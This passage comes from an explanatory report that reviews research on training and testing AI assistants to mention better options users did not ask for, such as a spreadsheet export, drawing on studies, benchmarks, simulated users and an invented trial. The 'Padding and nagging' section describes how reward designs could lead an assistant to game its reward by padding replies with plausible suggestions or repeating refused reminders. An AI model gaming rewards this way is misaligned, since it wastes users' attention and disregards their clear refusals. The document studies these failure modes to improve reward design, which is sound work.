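*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a narrower version to coding assistants, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. Predictable code gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write that code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, Empower selects the longest stretch of code whose combined probability stays above a cut-off.

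Suppose the cut-off is 80% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of about 88%, but adding the fourth brings it down to 44%. The assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, without human ratings. They had 18 people use this assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the untrained one made 333. People accepted a slightly larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions, 8.1% against 6.2%, and 78% of people said they would rather use it. Participants didn't rate its suggestions as significantly more relevant.

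Empower teaches restraint, but it would never bring up an export, because a surprising option is exactly what the cut-off excludes.

### Talking about values before training

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) starts from the view that people construct many of their preferences and need help doing so. Its system builds a separate reward model for each person through a conversation. It shows the person varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks for a critique of each. A language model guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others. The person says whether these matter and can start again if they have changed their mind. The system then asks about an example it finds hard to classify. The whole conversation becomes the prompt for a language model that judges new behaviour on the person's behalf.

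In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents was behaving respectfully. After adjusting for uneven categories, the reward models predicted these judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% without the reflective conversation. In the other study, nine people judged dilemmas faced by a self-driving car, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. Simple neural networks did better in that study, reaching 79% with more examples from each person. The reflective method seems most useful when people disagree and there is little data about each of them.

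The participants came from one university, and the studies tested predictions but didn't show that an agent trained on them would behave better. But a third of the people in the first study revised their definition of respect during the conversations, and several said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider it. The other methods mostly don't prompt this kind of rethinking.

A conversation like this could help an assistant learn that Joan retypes her list to check every name. It takes about 16 minutes, which is too long for one formula but might suit Daniel or someone who uses the same assistant every day. It can also influence what people say they want. If the system suggests "saves time" as a feature to consider, Ruth may start to care about saving time because of the suggestion, and the reward model will record this as her own value.

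### A policy for choosing what to do

A developer could combine these abilities and train the assistant to decide when to use each. Jo and colleagues propose a policy with two stages. In the first, the assistant uses the conversation so far to choose one of their four actions: widening the options, asking for information, helping the user form an intention, or answering. In the second, it decides what to say, such as which option to mention. They doubt that an assistant could learn both stages from ratings alone, because it could say so many different things. Splitting the decision makes it easier to learn, and so does limiting the content to what suits the subject, such as established teaching methods for a student.

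They suggest training the first stage as a contextual bandit, a method that tries different actions in similar situations and gradually favours those with the best results. For example, an assistant could answer half of 1,000 requests for tidying formulas directly and widen the options for the other half. If the second group had saved more time after a month, even after subtracting the time spent reading and replying, the assistant would learn to widen the options more often for such requests.

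That would work for the average user, but the policy would need some clue to treat Joan differently. Jo and colleagues admit that prompts are very weak evidence of a person's state of mind. They call for records of long conversations in which people also report their goals and doubts. They have not trained such a policy, so there are no results. A developer who tried it should add a fifth action, which is to answer and then mention an option.

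### Simulated users who already know what they want

Most simulated users in this research have a fixed goal before the conversation starts. In CollabLLM's writing task, the simulated user can see a finished article that counts as satisfactory. It is told to be vague at first, so it seems to be still deciding, but the article never changes. STaR-GATE's simulated people have fixed descriptions, and the shopper in RLHS has a fixed requirement. The assistant can earn a high reward most quickly by uncovering what the simulated user already wants, so it learns to ask good questions about a request but gets little practice at widening it.

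*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes a similar limit in proactive search tools, going back to 1990s programs that suggested documents based on what people read. Such tools infer needs from past behaviour and choose from predefined actions, so they do worst when the user is missing something found in neither. PROPER partly avoids the problem because it learns from considerations covered in other conversations. But if the assistants in those conversations had all written formulas, PROPER would have no example of an export.

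A better simulated user would have an underlying goal but know only some of the ways to reach it. The simulated administrator would want a clean list with less work but know only about typing and formulas. She could not ask for an export, but she could judge one once the assistant mentioned it, using facts the assistant couldn't see, such as how long her typing takes. The reward would depend on how her next few Mondays went. With this change, CollabLLM's method could reward a sentence about the export instead of only penalizing it.

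Some of the other simulated users should work at clinics that have disabled the export, and some should refuse it for good reasons, as Joan does. If every simulated user benefited from the export, the assistant would learn to recommend it to everyone. Even with this variety, the training would help only as far as the simulated users behaved like real ones.

### Padding and nagging

A developer could instead reward suggestions directly, but that would teach an assistant to make too many. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the reward for each suggestion that looks relevant, and the penalty for its tokens is 0.02, as in the earlier example. Each suggestion then raises the reward by 0.08, whether or not anyone uses it. After the export, the assistant will add advice about backups, a shortcut for sorting and anything else that sounds plausible. CollabLLM's length penalty wouldn't stop this in long replies,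 because at 0.0005 per token it reaches its maximum of 1 after 2,000 tokens, and further text adds no penalty.

Rewarding only the suggestions that users accept would remove most of the padding but could cause nagging. If acceptance earns 1, each reminder carries a penalty of 0.02, and the administrator has a 10% chance of accepting each time, another reminder earns 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 on average, however often she has refused, so the assistant would never have a reason to stop. If the penalty doubled with each reminder, the assistant would stop after the third, though a clear refusal should stop it sooner.

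PROPER's budget prevents too many additions, but its formula always selects *k* considerations, even for someone who only wants a synonym. The last model may leave them out, since it is instructed to include unmentioned considerations only when the situation warrants it. Developers could train this restraint more directly by including many requests that are best answered without suggestions. That would also help reduce needless questions. In the CollabLLM study, a user of the model that was instructed to be proactive complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

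Too strong a penalty would teach the assistant to give only the literal answer again. If the developer subtracted 0.2 from the reward for every suggestion that a user ignored, mentioning the export would lower the reward by 0.08 on average, because nine users in ten would ignore it. The assistant would learn not to mention it, although the tenth user might save 90 hours a year. A reward based on the time users saved and the time they spent reading would avoid this, because the nine who ignored the suggestion would each have lost a minute at most.

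## Testing whether raised alternatives help

To reward an assistant for saving people time, a developer has to measure the time saved. If the assistant tells the administrator about the export, the developer needs to know whether the export was new to her, whether it works better for her than retyping, whether she could easily have ignored the suggestion, and whether she still approves of it after living with the result.

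The usual scores miss much of this. She would rate a bare formula highly because she doesn't know what it left out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, reports that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

Acceptance rates at least record what people did, but people accept a lot of poorly timed help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested an assistant that offered help unprompted. On average, people accepted 68% of its offers when the timing was good, 44% when it was random and 39% when it was bad. An acceptance rate would also count Ruth as a success if she took the export because it was the middle item of three. It would count Joan as a failure because she didn't accept the offer, although she only had to read one sentence before going back to checking names.

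Novelty is hard to measure, because asking the administrator whether she has heard of the export tells her about it. A researcher can instead ask her beforehand to list every way she can think of to produce the appointment list. Her answers give a rough picture of her awareness set. Asking her afterwards whether she already knew about the export is easier but less reliable, since people often feel that they knew something all along.

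### Whether assistants mention the better option

The existing test closest to the administrator's case is *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 8,115 XY problems, which are familiar to help desks. In one, a baker whose icing keeps sliding off the cupcakes asks how to thicken it, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. A language model wrote 6,272 of the questions from WikiHow articles. Another 1,741 came from Stack Overflow and related forums, and the researchers collected the other 102 by hand, on subjects such as cooking and sewing.

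Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged replies from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and applied the same tests to answers that people had written:

| | Answers the request as asked | Mentions a better route | Focuses on the better route | Identifies the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, models | 75–86% | 59–71% | 35–41% | 47–60% |
| Stack Overflow, accepted human answers | 66% | 67% | 52% | 81% |
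| Hand-collected, models | 82–86% | 48–63% | 29–36% | 45–52% |
| Hand-collected, human answers | 46% | 95% | 82% | 79% |

The forum comparison favors people, because the researchers chose threads in which someone had already pointed out an XY problem and took the better route from the same human answers they then scored. But the models clearly could have done more. When they had to choose between a literal reply and one that addressed the underlying goal, they picked the second for 71 to 84% of the Stack Overflow questions. Telling them the user's goal made them focus on the better route up to twice as often, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro then matched people, and only on the forum questions.

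A reply gets credit for identifying the misconception only if it recommends the better route and doesn't encourage the original approach. The reply that suits the administrator best, which willingly writes her formula and then mentions the export, would get no credit. Training an assistant to score well on this measure might make it argue with people about their formulas.

The benchmark also can't detect an assistant that suggests alternatives to everyone. Yerukola and colleagues removed 253 of the 1,994 forum questions because GPT-5 judged that a literal answer would help more. Those 253 would have made good controls, since someone in each thread had mentioned an XY problem and may have been wrong.

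*AcCoRD* (2026) tests whether an assistant can prompt a wish that the user didn't start with. For example, a simulated shopper looking for running shoes may not think of carbon-fibre plates until the assistant mentions a shoe that has one. No direct question could have brought out this "triggered preference" earlier. The benchmark has 200 shopping and travel scenarios, and the best of five models satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of them. Triggered preferences were among the hardest to satisfy, along with preferences for things that weren't available. However, the simulated shopper's instructions include the preference from the start, with a note to reveal it only if the assistant mentions the feature. The shopper is therefore more like Maya, who had a dormant liking for the export, than like Ruth.

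### Counting false alarms

An assistant that always speaks up will never miss an opportunity to help, so a fair test needs cases where it should stay quiet. According to *PRISM* (2026), more than half of the offers from existing proactive agents were false alarms, or offers that nobody needed. The paper's proposed training method cut that share to 23%.

*Speak When You See It* (2026) compared 12 published results for systems that guide people through practical tasks with a policy that speaks at set times, whatever the person is doing. None of the 12 beat the timed policy, and the only one that tied with it did so by speaking every time. GPT-5.2 spoke at 70% of the moments that called for it, but also at 69.5% of the moments that called for silence. With the same rate of false alarms, the timed policy would have spoken at about 89% of the right moments. The right moments presumably come at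 fairly predictable intervals in such tasks, which makes the timed policy harder to beat than it would be in an office chat.

The two papers define false alarms differently. *PRISM* counts the share of offers that were unnecessary, and the other paper counts how often the assistant spoke when it should have stayed quiet. Suppose an assistant could help 100 out of 1,000 people, and it speaks to 90 of them and to 180 of the other 900. Its false alarm rate is two-thirds by *PRISM*'s definition (180 of 270 offers) and 20% by the other paper's (180 of 900 people).

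More reasoning can make a model's judgment worse. *ProAgentBench* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether someone with several browser tabs open needed help. It correctly said no when it answered directly, but when it reasoned step by step, it imagined difficulties the person might be having and said yes.

The labels in these tests can also be wrong. *ProAgent* (2025) points out that people who mark when they needed help may leave out moments when they would have welcomed it. If the administrator watched a recording of her Monday, she would probably mark the point where her formula failed but not the two hours of typing. A scorer who relied on her labels would then count a suggestion about the export as a false alarm.

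### Benchmarks of human agency

Other benchmarks measure whether assistants leave people in control. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and o3, another OpenAI model, scored the replies by starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The average scores, as percentages, were:

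| Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42.1 |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6 |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2 |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5 |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0 |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2 |

None of these involves raising a better option that the user didn't ask for. The closest is correcting misinformation, in which the user sends a dense paragraph containing one false claim and doesn't ask for anything. Most replies neither corrected nor repeated the claim.

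In the test of unusual values, a user might say that they care deeply about palindromes, then face a choice between a palindrome and more money. The assistant loses points for pushing them towards the money. Joan's assistant should likewise accept that she wants to read every name. Anthropic's models scored highest across the six behaviours but lowest on this one, at 25.1%, so a high total can hide a low score on the behaviour that matters most to a particular user. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a leaderboard. The averages also include old models, and the newest ones scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions.

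A later benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), found that models scored relatively low on giving information in a way that preserves people's autonomy, and that they tended to intrude on users' planning. An assistant can complete a task and still take over reasoning the person needed to do.

### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to judge the replies. Kaur and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 score PROPER. To check their judge, o3, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the people's average, while a single person scored 0.32 against the average of the others.

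This suggests that a model can stand in for a stranger who reads a conversation, but not necessarily for someone who took part in it, such as the administrator, who has to retype the list next Monday. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 rated customer-service conversations that the participants had just rated. Its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher by 55%.

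### Studies with people

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes ProAIDE, a proactive programming assistant that lets programmers apply a suggestion, engage with it, dismiss it or ignore it. A tester can learn more from these four responses than from an acceptance rate, because dismissing a suggestion takes attention and ignoring it may not. Codellaborator, another proactive programming assistant, makes fewer suggestions when programmers ignore them, which could be a mistake when the user is only busy. Users liked ProAIDE's short explanations and previews, and Codellaborator made its users more aware of what the AI was doing, but these reactions don't show that anyone wrote better programs.

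Google tested a proactive health assistant, the "Wayfinding AI", on a larger group of 130 people in the United States (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025, *Towards better health conversations*). The assistant asks up to three questions at each turn and shows its best answer so far in a separate column. Each person discussed a real health question with it and with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model, in random order. Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for how helpful and relevant it was, how well it understood their goals and how it tailored the conversation. Conversations about the cause of symptoms lasted 4.96 turns on average with the Wayfinding AI, compared with 3.29 with the ordinary model.

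People may have talked longer because they were interested or because the assistant made them work harder for an answer. They gave their ratings straight after each conversation, and the study reports no later follow-up. The column layout was also new, so the questions may not be the only cause of the difference. Each person used both assistants, so what they learned from the first could affect how they used the second. Randomizing the order balances this out on average, but the design wouldn't work for testing whether to mention an export, because once the administrator has heard about it, nobody can find out what she would have done without knowing.

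Khan and colleagues had a researcher secretly play the assistant while fourteen people explored a public dashboard about killings by police in the United States and thought aloud. The researcher watched their screens and sent messages when help seemed useful. From these sessions, Khan and colleagues identified three ways for an assistant to behave: staying silent, asking whether the person wants help, and helping directly. The researcher stepped in unprompted 70 times, and people took up the help in 38 of those cases.

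In one session, a participant kept exploring figures for Illinois without finding the state's page, so the operator pointed it out. This is much like telling the administrator about an export. In another, the operator offered to explain a term, and the participant politely declined. Khan and colleagues caution that when people accept help, that doesn't show it was the best help to give. Many of the offers people didn't take up were badly timed.

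They then built SpotMe, an assistant that makes the same three-way choice, and tried it with 16 people. Thirteen gave it at least 5 out of 7 for stepping in at appropriate moments, but one participant felt pressure when it responded to a half-formed thought, and another worried that suggestions about where to look next could bias the search. For future use, seven participants allowed direct help, four wanted SpotMe to ask first, two wanted silence, and three said it depended on the situation. Neither study had a comparison group without the assistant, so they show how people like to receive help but not whether the help improved their conclusions.

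### Revision burden and path dependence

Jo and colleagues propose two measures that don't require asking people how they feel. Revision burden is the work a user does to repair a result, such as rewording a prompt or starting over. A heavy burden suggests the assistant carried out the request before the user had worked out what they wanted. Path dependence is how closely the final work resembles the assistant's first suggestion, even after several rounds of changes, which should reveal anchoring.

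A finished application may resemble the first suggestion because the suggestion was good, so resemblance alone doesn't prove that it anchored anyone. Randomising the first suggestion would help separate the two explanations. Suppose Daniel and other pharmacists with similar backgrounds each receive one of two draft applications at random and revise it. If, on a scale where 1 means identical, their finished applications have an average similarity of 0.8 to the draft they received and 0.5 to the one they didn't, the difference of 0.3 is an estimate of how much the first draft influenced the result.

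Neither measure would detect the administrator's problem, which is false satisfaction. Her formula works, so her revision burden is low. She keeps using it, so path dependence is high, but it would be just as high if she had considered the export and rejected it. Jo and colleagues recommend looking at what users want at every stage of a task, though. For instance, a programmer may be happy with code they don't understand until the bugs appear, which is a good reason to check again later.

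### Simulated users

Jo and colleagues point out that a real person can't experience both versions of a conversation. A researcher can run a simulated user through both from the same starting point, at little cost, but simulated users don't behave much like people.

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, using the same assistant throughout. On their index of similarity to human users, people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered details and seldom complained. When GPT-4o played the user, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. In a small test, the researchers told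 one simulated user to behave more like the people they had observed, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The people were playing assigned roles, so real customers might differ even more from simulated users.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator could also change an agent's success rate, by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four evaluation suites for simulators missed a simulated user that gave one agent kinder feedback than it gave the others, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

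A patient, polite simulated administrator would thank the assistant for every suggestion and never tire of them. A more serious problem is that the model playing her already contains information about exports. Instructing it to play someone who doesn't know about them may change what she says without removing that information from the model.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with obscure products and organisations. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb", and told the model that the person it was playing had never heard of the real item. Two models, asked 96 times each whether the person knew the item, always answered no. Yet simulated people rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale, and the gap appeared in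 all five models tested. They rated real items with documented hazards 0.36 points lower than the invented ones when the scale was directly about the hazard.

Some of the gap may come from the names, since an invented name can sound less convincing than a real one. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. But *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also reports that models struggle to "unknow" things when they play less knowledgeable people. In a test at the clinic, the simulated administrator might follow her script and say she has never heard of exports, then welcome one much faster than a real person would. The test would then overestimate how many people benefit from the suggestion.

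Some newer simulators track what the user has learned so far. *KnowSim* (2026) updates the simulated user's knowledge during the conversation. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the simulated user wishes that start out undiscovered and become clear as the assistant asks about them or shows related options. This is closer to how the administrator would find out what she wants. But the researchers derive those wishes from a finished piece of work before the conversation starts, so the simulated user can't discover any others. Simulators also can't show how a real month at the clinic went.

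### An illustrative trial

A developer could test whether suggestions help real users by recruiting 2,000 people who ask an assistant about a recurring office task. Each person first lists the methods they can think of. The developer then randomly assigns half of them to receive a plain answer and the other half to receive the same answer, plus one alternative whenever the assistant thinks it has a better one. Experts who don't know which group each person is in judge whether a better option exists for that person. In this example, whose figures are all invented, they find one for 200 of the 1,000 people in each group.

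The assistant suggests an alternative to 150 of the 200 people it could help and to 160 of the 800 it couldn't. Forty of the 150 had already listed the option, so it is new to 110, and 44 of those try it. Over the next month, 33 of the 44 save six hours each, while the other 11 find it doesn't suit them and lose an hour each. Of the 160 people who got a false alarm, 40 follow it up and lose an hour each. Reading a suggestion takes a minute. In the plain-answer group, five people find the better option on their own and save six hours each.

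| Hours per 1,000 people | Plain answer | Answer plus alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by switching to a better method | 30 | 198 |
| Lost on options that didn't suit | 0 | 51 |
| Spent reading suggestions | 0 | 5 |
| Net saving | 30 | 142 |

The suggestions save 112 hours per 1,000 people, or about seven minutes per person on average. Most people save no time, so the average comes from large savings for a few. People followed up 84 of the 310 suggestions (27%), and a developer who looked only at that acceptance rate might remove the feature.

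The result depends heavily on the mix of requests. If a better option existed for only 20 in every 1,000 people and all other rates stayed the same, the suggestions would waste about 37 hours. A trial of only people like the administrator would therefore greatly overstate the feature's benefit to everyone else.

Two thousand people would probably be too few. If the time people spend on these tasks has a standard deviation of five hours, the developer would need about 31,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would need fewer if the assistant also recorded what it would have suggested to people in the plain-answer group. The developer could then compare people who received a suggestion with those who would have received one. That comparison requires roughly 3,000 such people in each group, which means enrolling about 10,000 participants per group.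 SpotMe already keeps a similar record of help it evaluated but withheld.

After a month, the researchers would ask everyone which method they now use, how long it takes and whether they are happy with the answer they got. They would ask people who ignored a suggestion whether it had bothered them. They would also describe the alternative to people in the plain-answer group and ask whether they wished they had known about it. This group would not have spent a month getting used to the alternative before judging it, though the description could still sway them.

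The trial would still miss some effects. If the administrator told a colleague in the other group about the export, both groups would benefit and the measured difference would shrink, so assigning whole clinics to one version or the other would be safer. The experts can recognise only options they already know about. Testing a single suggestion can't show how people would feel after hundreds. Counting only hours would make Joan look better off with the export even if she started missing double bookings, so the researchers would have to count errors too.

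Approval is the hardest outcome to interpret. Some of the 33 people who switched may approve of the new method only because the suggestion led them to use it for a month. The hours they saved provide a partial check on this, but a similar trial of career advice for people like Daniel would have no comparable measure.
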